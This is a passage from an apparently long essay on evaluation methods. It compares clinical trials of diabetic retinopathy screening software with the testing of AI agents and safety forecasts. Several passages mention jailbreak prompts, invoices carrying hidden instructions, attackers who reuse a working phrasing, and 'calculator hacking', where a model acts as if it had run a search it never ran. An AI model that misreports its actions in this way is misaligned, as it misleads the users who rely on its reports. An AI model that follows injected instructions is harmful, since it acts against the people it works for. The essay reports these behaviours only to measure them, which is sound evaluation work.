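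The same selection can distort a comparison between models. Suppose an old and a new model each give a bad answer to 1% of prompts, but not to the same ones. If testers build a set from the old model's failures, the old model will score zero and the new one about 99%, although neither is safer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks and lower rates for two previous models. OpenAI says the lower rates are expected because the automated attackers that wrote the prompts were told to break earlier models. Some of Astra's lead on that set may therefore come from the choice of prompts. A fairer comparison would use prompts chosen without reference to either model's answers.

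Enrichment does little harm in a test for a dangerous capability, because the tester wants to know whether the model can do something at all. One reliable success at planning an attack is informative even if no ordinary user ever asks for such a plan. Enrichment becomes a problem when someone treats the score as an estimate of how often the behavior will occur in ordinary use.

### Reweighting a hard test to match real use

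Testers can sometimes convert results from an enriched test into an estimate for ordinary use. They divide the cases into types, measure the failure rate for each type, and weight each rate by that type's share of real tasks:

expected failure rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Suppose a company tests its invoice agent on 100 invoices of each of three types.

| Type of invoice | Failures in the test | Share of real invoices | Contribution to the expected rate |
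|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 of 100 | 97.9% | 0.98% |
| Supplier's bank details have changed | 5 of 100 | 2% | 0.10% |
| Contains hidden instructions | 20 of 100 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The agent failed on 26 of the 300 test invoices, or 8.7%, but the expected failure rate in use is 1.1%. Nearly all of that estimate comes from a single failure among the ordinary invoices, where the true rate could be from about 0.03% to 5.4%. To estimate the overall rate more precisely, the company should test many more ordinary invoices. The difficult invoices are useful for learning how the agent fails and for estimating the rate of particularly costly errors.

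The calculation works only if testers know how common each type of case is in real use, have tested every type that matters, and have used test cases that resemble the real ones within each type. The IDx-DR correction met these conditions fairly well, because the trial recorded how each person was recruited and included 403 ordinary recruits without the disease. A set of prompts collected because they once caused trouble usually meets none of these conditions.

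In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used models' failure rates on the company's difficult prompts to predict their failure rates after release. For each kind of bad output, they fitted a curve relating the two rates in three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. In a wider comparison across several releases, they looked at 13 cases in which a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts had indicated the right direction of change in 7 of the 13, about what would be expected by chance.

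### Tests drawn from real traffic

Williams and colleagues had more success with a method that avoids the correction by starting from ordinary use. They call it deployment simulation, and it works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in service, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
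3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader and use it to estimate how often each kind occurs.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

Replaying conversations is close to the sequential enrolment in the EyeArt trial. Another advantage is that models rarely treat the replayed conversations as a test. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using only data from users who allowed this. The simulation indicated the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

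The simulation did less well against a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

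Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, revised them afterwards without looking at the outcomes, then corrected mistakes they found after seeing the outcomes. Because of these changes, they rightly do not present their final comparison with the difficult prompts as a confirmatory test.

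OpenAI now publishes such forecasts before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. The grader's errors matter a great deal at rates this low, for the same reason that most positive results are false in a clinic where few patients have the disease. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are bad and the grader catches 9 of them. If it wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, it will raise about 10 false alarms, and more than half of its flags will be wrong. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, over 90% will be wrong. The grader can still be used to compare two models if it makes the same errors on both, but the absolute rates it produces will be unreliable.

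The forecasts can be checked later only if the method stays stable. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with what happened.

Agents are harder to replay than conversations because the new model may run a command that the old one never did, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm being studied. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent. At first, a third model that compared each imitation with the real run mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to the network, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% means the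 two are indistinguishable. OpenAI later ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 such tasks, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about coding work inside OpenAI, but customers who give the agent access to a bank account or a medical database are a different population.

Outside researchers cannot see a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

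### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, a formula known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3%, so an agent that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To show that it fails no more than once a day, the tester would need about three million clean runs. The true limit is higher if the runs only repeat a few dozen tasks.

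The rule also applies to the eye trials. IDx-DR flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, but with so few people, it could still miss up to about 17% of such cases. The shortcut gives 19% because it is less exact for small samples.

Enrichment can lower this limit. Suppose an agent can do serious damage only when a task involves deleting files, and 1% of tasks do. If the tester spends all 1,000 runs on such tasks and sees no failures, the upper limit is 0.3% of that 1%, or 30 failures a day instead of 3,000. This limit is 100 times lower, but it holds only if the tester is right about which tasks can lead to serious damage.

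Testers can also extract more information from each case. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may produce something harmful on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each prompt produces a harmful answer, even if p is tiny. The highest p in a sample usually increases with the number of prompts, and they found that it does so in a regular way. If they plot −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest prompts against the logarithm of the number of prompts, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to larger samples.

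Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a p of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a p of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from a test in which almost every answer was harmless.

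Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From 900 prompts, they forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention but too rough for an endpoint, because the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

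### Misusers, changing uses and missing cases

All of these estimates assume that future cases will resemble the sampled ones. Patients cannot change their retinas to fool the software, but a person who wants help with a weapon will try different prompts until one works and then use it again. Suppose a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards occurs by accident once in 10 million requests. If someone posts it online, thousands of people may use it the same day, and the failure rate will jump even though the model has not changed. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers do not adapt in this way. For attackers who do, the rate of success within a given number of attempts, as in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, is a more useful measure than the share of ordinary requests that lead to a failure.

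Ordinary use changes as well. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. People also give more capable agents new kinds of work. If last year's agent could not manage a company's payroll, the company would not have used it for that, so last year's records contain no payroll tasks for testing this year's agent.

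The most severe failures may be missing from any sample of a practical size. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million replayed ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and reweighting the results, as in the file-deletion example. They concede that this will not be enough if a new tool allows a kind of failure that older conversations would not bring out. Red-teamers then have to invent the cases. If they find a way to cause a disaster, they have shown that it can happen but not how often it will, so the developer has to decide what to do based mainly on how bad it would be.

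## Testing under the conditions of use

A trial can recruit the right patients and still overestimate a retinal system's performance if specialists take the photographs. In a clinic, the system consists of software, a camera, an internet connection, a set of instructions and a staff member who has other duties. A failure in any of these can leave a patient with a wrong result or no result. The IDx-DR trial tested all of them together.

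### New operators in ordinary clinics

The ten practices in the trial chose operators from their existing staff. The operators had to confirm that they had never photographed an eye. They then took a four-hour course on taking pictures, improving those the software rejected, and submitting pictures for analysis. They received no further training during the trial. According to Innolitics, each operator also documented that they had successfully imaged 10 people before the trial began.

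IDx had developed the course in earlier rounds of testing with untrained photographers. Its target for the course was that newly trained operators would get four usable photographs from at least 80% of the people who completed the procedure. In the trial, they did so for 96%.

The operators followed fixed steps, which Abràmoff and colleagues describe:

1. Take two photographs of each eye and submit them.
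2. If the software rejects them, try again, up to three attempts in total. The software indicates whether the problem is the area covered or the image quality.
3. After three failures, widen the pupils with eye drops, wait up to 30 minutes, and make up to three more attempts.
4. If these also fail, record "insufficient quality".

Among participants who got a result, 64.7% did so on the first attempt and another 11.7% on the second or third. The remaining 23.6% needed the drops, and most of them then succeeded on the first attempt. These figures imply that without drops, the software would have returned a result for about 73% of participants with a reference grading, instead of 96.1%. The tested product therefore includes the drops as well as the algorithm.

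AEYE-DS also had novice operators, who could make up to six attempts. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* reports that about 12% of participants needed dilating drops and that imageability was 99.1%. The imageability figure excludes people without a usable reference grading. The trial enrolled 531 people, of whom 462 were fully analysable.

### The fall in sensitivity from 97% to 87%

The almost identical version of IDx-DR that researchers had tested on a laboratory dataset found 97% of cases, compared with 87% in the trial. The share of missed cases was therefore about four times as high in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons:

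- The readers who set the reference standard had wider, more detailed photographs than the software did, while the laboratory experts had graded the software's own pictures.
- Experienced photographers took the reference pictures, which were better than those taken by clinic staff after four hours of training.
- The trial was prospective and set out to screen everyone it enrolled, which reduced selection and spectrum bias compared with laboratory studies.

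The trial cannot separate these effects, and better training could reduce only the second. The first concerns the reference standard, so the software may have read its pictures just as well in the clinics as in the laboratory. This effect could account for much of the gap. In the later trial of the handheld camera, changing only the reference standard lowered sensitivity from 97.3% to 79.6% on the same pictures.

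### Patients who get no result

The software gave no disease result for 33 of the 852 participants with a reference grading, and 10 of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. The main analysis left out all 33, but they could reasonably be counted in two other ways.

| Treatment of the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as cleared, so the 10 are missed | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |
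| Counted as referred | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

The right choice depends on what the clinic does next with these patients. IDx-DR's label tells clinics to retest or refer them at once. The last row describes a clinic that follows this instruction, and the middle row describes one that sends the patients home. Counting all 33 as errors would have given a sensitivity of 83.2% and a specificity of 86.3%, and the trial would still have rejected both null hypotheses.

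Leaving patients out can bias the results more when the sickest are the hardest to photograph. In the IDx-DR trial, 48% of the 73 participants without a full analysis had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not grade, compared with 10% of the others. Black participants were also overrepresented among the 73. In EyeArt's enriched primary care cohort, sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 92.9% without the ungradable eyes and 88.5% with them counted as missed. For vision-threatening disease, it fell from 91.7% (22 of 24 eyes) to 78.6% (22 of 28). These numbers are small, and some of the four extra eyes may belong to the same patient, but Eyenuk was right to publish both versions. Many researchers don't publish both, and *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a count of nearly 31 studies that left ungradable images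 out of their results.

A maker can raise imageability by accepting worse pictures, so a high figure is not always a good sign. In an Indian field study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the software graded 99.5% of eyes. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software rejected only about 8% of those 50. A trial should therefore check whether the system rejects the right pictures, as well as how many it rejects.

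### Patients whose right answer is unknown

The trial paper's worst-case sensitivity of 80.7% assumes that the software was wrong about all 40 participants without a complete reference grading. The FDA's summary gives the same figure but counts 35 ungraded participants and assumes that they all had the disease. It also reports insufficient image quality for 38 of 857 participants, rather than the paper's 33 of 852, although it uses the paper's numbers elsewhere. The ungraded and poor-image groups total 73 people in both versions, so five people seem to have moved from one group to the other. The percentage can't be used to determine which account is right, because it would result if the software had cleared about 16 of the paper's 40 ungraded participants or flagged about 15 of the FDA's 35.

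On the paper's account, an even more pessimistic calculation would also count the 10 diseased participants without a software result as missed. Sensitivity would then be about 173 of 224, or 77%, too close to the null hypothesis of 75% for the trial to pass. These assumptions are unlikely to all hold at once, but if they did, 73 people, fewer than a tenth of those who completed the procedures, would be enough to change the trial's conclusion.

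### The same software without eye drops

In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested IDx-DR at a German diabetes hospital that photographed patients' eyes without using pupil-dilating drops. Of 1,716 patients, 133 had no pictures or an incomplete set, and the software rejected the pictures of another 438. The remaining 66.7% got a result, not far below the 73% implied by the trial figures.

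Where the software gave a result, it found 165 of 183 patients with more than mild retinopathy, or 90.2%. Counting patients without a result, it found 165 of the 313 who had the disease at that level, or 52.7%. If the hospital referred everyone without a result, the figure would rise to 295 of 313, or 94%, but the hospital would send 900 patients, more than half of the total, to an eye specialist.

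The hospital's patients were also harder to screen than those in a family practice. They had lived with diabetes for 17 years on average, and 18% had more than mild retinopathy. The study compared the software with an ophthalmologist's examination, a weaker standard than a reading centre. Still, the low share of usable results is what one would expect without a step that nearly a quarter of the trial's participants had needed.

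The hospital also tried RetCAD, a program that returns a score for every photograph, even one that it marks as too poor to use. RetCAD missed 80 patients with more than mild retinopathy, compared with 18 for IDx-DR. Some of the additional patients it missed were ones for whom IDx-DR gave no result. Reporting "insufficient quality" and referring those patients would have been safer than relying on RetCAD's score.

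### Google's retinal system in Thailand

Google had run into similar problems in Thailand before 2020. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and a clinic could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist to read its photographs. Google's software could read them within 10 minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory was above 90%. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to see how the system fitted into their work.

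*Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, MIT Technology Review's account of the study, reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also had to upload each image, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

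Google's researchers responded by having eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, so that a rejected picture no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it took up the specialists' time, which the software was supposed to save.

The algorithm itself did well in a larger study, which screened patients from December 2018 to March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. For vision-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The retina specialists who checked every image had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. The study excluded people whom staff could not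 photograph in either eye. Its results make the nurses' difficulties more instructive, because the lighting, the network and the rule for rejected images had caused delays and wasted trips around an accurate algorithm. (Whether screening of this kind preserves sight is a separate question, for trials of patient benefit.)

Rejection rates still vary widely. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of retinal systems in clinical practice, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable.

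### Repeating the same examination

A patient's result should not depend on who operates the camera. To test this for IDx-DR, three operators using two cameras performed the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 trial participants. The software returned a disease result for 235 of the 240 sets of pictures, and 234 of these (99.6%) matched the participant's usual result.

For EyeArt, three operators photographed 62 eyes, and the referral output was the same for all three in 90.3% of them. IDx-DR's reported figure was much higher, but the two makers counted differently. IDx left out the five sets without a result and gave credit for every set that matched. Eyenuk counted an eye as consistent only if all three outputs agreed, and treated "ungradable" as an output. Under a rule closer to Eyenuk's, IDx-DR was consistent for 22 of 24 participants (92%), who got the same disease result all ten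 times. AEYE-DS gave the same result for all three operators in 43 of 44 comparisons (97.7%) with one photograph per eye. The samples are too small to rank the three systems.

With EyeArt, changing the operator added almost nothing to the ordinary variation between one photograph and the next. When one operator photographed the same eye twice, the referral output changed about 6% of the time. When three operators photographed the same eye, all three outputs agreed 90.3% of the time, which means that any two would differ about 6.5% of the time.

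A system can be repeatable without being accurate. For example, software that cleared every patient would be perfectly repeatable. Repeatability also depends on which patients take part, because those with healthy eyes or severe disease will nearly always get the same result, while borderline patients may not.

### Agents that refuse, time out or ask for help

An agent can also end a task without a usable result. Suppose a company tests its invoice agent on 200 invoices:

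| Outcome | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Handled correctly | 150 |
| Handled wrongly | 20 |
| Refused | 10 |
| Ran out of time | 8 |
| Asked a person for help | 12 |

The agent's success rate is 88% for the invoices it finished and 75% for all invoices. The rate for all invoices would rise to 81% if a clerk answered all 12 questions and the agent then handled those invoices correctly. As with the 33 patients, which rate to use depends on what happens next. A developer should publish all five counts so that customers can choose for themselves.

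An agent is sometimes right to stop, for example when an invoice contains hidden instructions, just as retinal software is right to reject a blurred picture. The answer key therefore has to specify whether the agent should stop on each task, so that the tester can calculate the sensitivity and specificity of its stopping.

Timeouts have no good equivalent in the eye trials, because rejecting a photograph does not change the eye. An agent that runs out of time may have sent a payment without recording it, and a clerk who sees no record may pay again. The tester therefore needs to inspect the accounts after every unfinished run. The time limit also affects the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. With a one-hour limit, GPT-5.6 Sol's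 score would probably fall much further than GPT-6 Astra's.

When an agent asks for help during a test, the result depends on who answers. If nobody does, a careful agent will fail tasks that it handled sensibly. If the engineer who designed the test answers, the agent will get better help than most customers can give. The closest match to the retinal trials would be to have ordinary clerks with the same training as customers' staff answer. The time they spend answering should also count against the agent, because an agent that asks about every invoice saves little work.

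### The person giving the instructions

In a preregistered trial at the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues tested how well members of the public handled medical problems with a language model's help. Participants did much worse than the model did alone, so testing the model without users would have badly overstated its value as a medical adviser.

For example, suppose a model reaches the right conclusion 95% of the time when it has all the facts. If users mention the decisive symptom only 60% of the time and accept the right answer 80% of the time, they will reach the right conclusion in only about 46% of cases (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80). A model that was always right when it had all the facts would raise this only to 48%, unless it also asked better questions or explained its answers more clearly.

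An agent that works alone for hours depends less on conversation, but somebody still has to give it the task. Test designers usually write complete, unambiguous instructions so that they can score the result fairly, but a busy clerk may write "sort out the Miller invoice" when there are two Miller invoices. Developers could follow IDx's approach by recruiting people who have never used the agent, giving them only the training that customers will get, and letting them write their own instructions.

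### Variation between runs and harnesses

An average success rate doesn't measure how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and fails on the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every run of every task. Over ten runs of each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 80% of tasks, but the second does so on only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). A company can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but it has to check all of the second agent's work.

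Testers could measure this as IDx did, by repeating each of a few dozen tasks ten times with different users and equipment, which for an agent means different harnesses. Repeating a task with the same instructions shows how much the model's own output varies, while changing the user or slowing the connection shows how much variation the surroundings add. The tasks should include borderline ones, since an agent will probably handle an easy one, such as an invoice for a round sum from a regular supplier, the same way every time.

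The main test should use the harness that customers will get, with the same permissions, tools and limits. A developer's test environment may have a fast connection, clean data and a login that never expires. If a customer's accounting program logs the agent out every 15 minutes, the developer's score does not cover those conditions, just as IDx-DR's trial does not cover a clinic that never uses eye drops. When customers can choose their own harness, the developer can test a few common ones and say which ones it tested, as the makers of the retinal systems do with cameras.

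### Benchmark scores and paid work

General-purpose agents can score much lower on tests that resemble paid work than on other benchmarks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The index, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional.

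This gap is not comparable to IDx-DR's fall from 97% to 87%, because both eye studies tested for the same thing, more than mild retinopathy. OSWorld and the Remote Labor Index use different tasks and standards, and matching a paid professional on a whole project is harder than completing a defined task on a computer. The comparison still rules out reading 72.6% as the share of a worker's tasks that the agent could take over.

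Scores on paid work are also rising quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. A buyer relying on a year-old result would badly underestimate current agents.

To measure how working conditions affect an agent, testers would have to keep the tasks and the answer key the same and change only the setting. A company could run 200 past invoices through the developer's test environment, then have its own clerks give the same invoices to the agent in a copy of the real accounts. If the agent handled 95% correctly in the first test and 80% in the second, at least 30 invoices would have gone wrong only in the second. The company could then check whether the clerks' instructions, the accounting program or the time limit caused those errors.

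## Checking performance across groups of people

A system can meet its targets on average and still miss many more cases in one group of people than in another. Retinal software may have this problem because pigment in the retina varies between ethnic groups and may affect the photographs, and because the lens of the eye tends to cloud with age. An AI agent may follow instructions better in English than in Swahili. To find such differences, testers carry out a subgroup analysis, calculating the results separately for each group.

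### Subgroups in the IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff and colleagues specified their subgroup analyses in advance and did not report results for groups of fewer than 10 people. They tested for effects of age, sex, race, ethnicity, HbA1c, lens status and clinic, and found no statistically significant effect on sensitivity. Only age had a significant effect on specificity, which was higher in people over 65 (p = 0.030, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if age had no effect). Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that this is because the surface of the retina often reflects a lot of light in younger people, and the software can mistake the reflections for the fatty deposits that come with macular oedema.

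That explanation is plausible, but the result could also be due to chance. Seven factors and two measures make 14 tests. If no factor had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Specifying the groups in advance stops researchers from picking them to suit the results, but it does not correct for the number of tests.

The findings of "no significant effect" need even more care because, in small groups, data compatible with equal performance are also compatible with large gaps. For example, if a group includes 50 people with the disease and the software detects 44 of them (88%), the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76% to 94%. The software could be missing anywhere from 6% to 24% of cases in that group.

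The trial paper does not report sensitivity by race or the number of Black participants with the disease. If prevalence was the same in every group, about 56 of the 231 Black participants and 126 of the 523 White participants in the main analysis had it. Suppose the software detected 90% of cases in White patients and 80% in Black patients, missing cases twice as often in Black patients. A trial with these numbers of participants would have less than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. The gap would have to be about 17 points for that chance to reach 80%. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same probability would require nearly 700 people with the disease in each group, and the trial had 198 in total.

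A later paper on the same system, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, nevertheless lists "lack of racial, ethnic and sex bias" among the things the pivotal trial validated. This is wrong, because the trial found no such bias but had little chance of finding one. Abràmoff and colleagues report more carefully that "no racial, ethnic or sex bias was identified" in their trial of the handheld camera. About 108 of that trial's 626 participants were Black, and at the trial's prevalence of 29%, only about 31 of them would have had the disease.

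Abràmoff and colleagues also argue from IDx-DR's design. The system uses separate detectors for particular kinds of damage, such as small bleeds, and this damage looks the same in patients of every race. This is a good reason to expect similar accuracy on clear photographs, but clinics could still get fewer usable photographs from some groups than from others.

### Black participants among the missing results

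The trial's own table of participants gives some cause for concern on this point. Black participants made up 28.2% of the people in the main analysis (231 of 819) but 46.6% of those left out of it (34 of 73). In other words, 12.8% of Black participants had no complete result, compared with 6.2% of everyone else. The usual test for two proportions gives:

z = (0.466 − 0.282) ÷ √[0.297 × 0.703 × (1/819 + 1/73)] ≈ 3.3

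Here 0.297 is the Black share of all 892 participants. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one in a thousand trials. Yet according to both the paper and the FDA's summary (in the copy at Innolitics), race did not differ significantly between the two sets of participants.

The choice of test may explain the contradiction. The table divides participants into nine racial categories, some with only one person. A joint chi-squared test of all nine gives a p-value of about 0.045, and with such small categories another version of the test could easily give one above 0.05. With only three categories (Black, White and everyone else), the p-value would be about 0.004. The two-group test also has a weakness, because it uses the most striking difference, chosen after the fact. But even multiplied by nine, to allow for nine possible comparisons, its p-value is only about 0.01.

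None of this shows that the software worked less well for Black participants. Of the 73 people left out, 40 lacked a complete reference grading, which may have had nothing to do with the software. The paper does not break down the two kinds of missing result by race. The 73 were also older (48% were 65 or over, compared with 31% of the others) and much more likely to have a clouded lens. If the Black participants were older, or came mostly from a clinic where photography was difficult, that could account for the difference. The company could settle this by publishing the race, age, lens status and clinic of the 73 together. For now, any figure for the software's accuracy in Black participants leaves out about one in eight of them, and how a trial counts such people can change its result.

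### A study large enough to compare groups

The London comparison of eight CE-marked systems had far more data. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, collected 202,886 consecutive screening encounters from 2021 and 2022, with about 1.2 million images of 126,365 people. White patients accounted for 32% of the encounters, Black patients for 17% and South Asian patients for 39%. The researchers invited 25 makers, and eight took part. They ran each maker's software on a secure server, without access to the human grades, and compared its results with the screening programme's final human grade for the worse eye.

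The researchers chose the sample size for proliferative retinopathy, the rarest and most serious outcome. They wanted enough encounters that, if a system had the same sensitivity in the three main ethnic groups, the lower ends of the three confidence intervals would be within one percentage point of each other. That took 200,000 encounters because so few patients have the condition. Proliferative retinopathy was present in 677 encounters with White patients and 374 with Black patients, according to the study's *Supplementary appendix* (2025). At a sensitivity of 90%, those numbers give lower bounds of about 87.5% and 86.5%, which just meets the goal.

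The results for severe disease were reassuring. The systems detected 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative cases and 96.7% to 99.8% of cases at the stage before that. Within each system, these rates typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, although the gap reached 7 points for the oldest patients. The programme's first-line human graders also did worse with older patients, referring every patient under 30 with active proliferative disease but only 88.5% of those aged 75 or over.

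False alarms varied much more between groups. Among patients with no visible retinopathy, the share flagged differed between groups by anywhere from half a percentage point to 44 points, depending on the system. The 44-point gap came from DRISTi, made by Artelus, which flagged 18.9% of these patients at ages 30 to 44 and 63.2% at 75 or over. Rudnicka and colleagues counted unreadable images as flagged, so cataracts may explain part of this gap.

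Among patients with no visible retinopathy, DRISTi also flagged 50.3% of White patients and 32.6% of Black patients. The White patients were older on average, but age explains little of the difference. If the risk of a false alarm depended only on age, the rates would have been about 43% and 40%.

The next table covers the study's main outcome, referable disease, which includes mild retinopathy with damage to the macula. It shows five of the eight systems and leaves out patients whose disease status the human graders could not determine.

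| System | Sensitivity, White patients | Sensitivity, Black patients | False positives, White patients | False positives, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 32.5% | 23.6% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 25.2% | 26.7% |

The direction of the gaps varied by system. DRISTi and Retmarker missed more disease in Black patients but gave them fewer false alarms, while EyeArt and MONA missed less disease in Black patients but gave them more false alarms. Six of the eight systems showed this kind of trade-off, which one would expect if a system in effect applied a stricter threshold to one group. OphtAI and one other system were worse for Black patients on both measures, so a difference in threshold can't fully explain their results. A tester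 who looked only at sensitivity would conclude that EyeArt treated the two groups almost equally, although it sent many more healthy Black patients for a further check.

Rudnicka and colleagues call the systems' performance "equitable", which is accurate for severe disease but overstated for referable disease as a whole. England's programme expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85%. DRISTi met this standard overall (87.2%) and for White patients, but not for Black patients. Black patients with referable disease had milder cases on average, which are harder to detect, but this does not fully explain the gap. Within the mildest referable grade, DRISTi detected 87.7% of cases in White patients and 80.4% in Black patients.

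In a study this large, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so Rudnicka and colleagues judged the gaps by their size. They also propose a better rule for approving systems: check the lower end of the confidence interval for the detection rate of severe disease in each relevant group, alongside the standard for human graders. Under such a rule, testing fewer people in a group would make approval harder, not easier. If the lower bound had to exceed 85%, a system tested on 50 people with the disease would have to detect it in at least 48 of them.

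### How often makers publish results by group

Few device makers publish enough for anyone to apply a rule like this. RAPS (2025) describes a review by Siontis and colleagues of about 900 FDA-authorised AI devices. Only 55.9% had a completed clinical performance study. Of those studies, 28.7% gave information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. Race is reported even less often. Earlier research found race or ethnicity in 3.6% of FDA authorisation summaries, according to BlackDoctor's *AI Medical Devices Are Moving Faster Than Clinical Validation*. OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA cleared clinical AI or machine learning devices* summarises a recent analysis of 24 devices for dementia, in which researchers could not find information on the training or validation data for 12.

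The makers of retinal systems do better than most, but their reporting still has large gaps. The FDA's summary for EyeArt, in the copy at Innolitics, lists participants by race but gives accuracy only by cohort and type of clinic. The cohort of consecutively enrolled primary care patients included just two Black people, too few for a meaningful separate figure. Digital Diagnostics later replaced the part of IDx-DR that judges image quality and tested the new version on the original trial's images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) shows that the number of participants with a result fell from 819 to 809 out of 850, but not whether the change affected some groups more than others. The company should have published that breakdown, given how many Black participants had no complete result in the original trial.

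The FDA's special controls for retinal software do not mention results by demographic group. More recent draft guidance, which Innolitics reproduces, recommends that makers of AI devices collect evidence on whether a device benefits people similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age.

Studies after approval can fill some of the gaps. In *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Galindez, Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of 225 patients screened with LumineticsCore at a New Orleans hospital. Of these patients, 69.0% were African American and 10.7% were White. The study found the system reliable in this population, but included too few White patients for a useful comparison. It also found that 29.8% of patients with a positive result did not attend their appointment with an eye specialist. If attendance differs between groups,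 a test that is equally accurate for everyone will still help some groups less.

### Groups that matter for an agent

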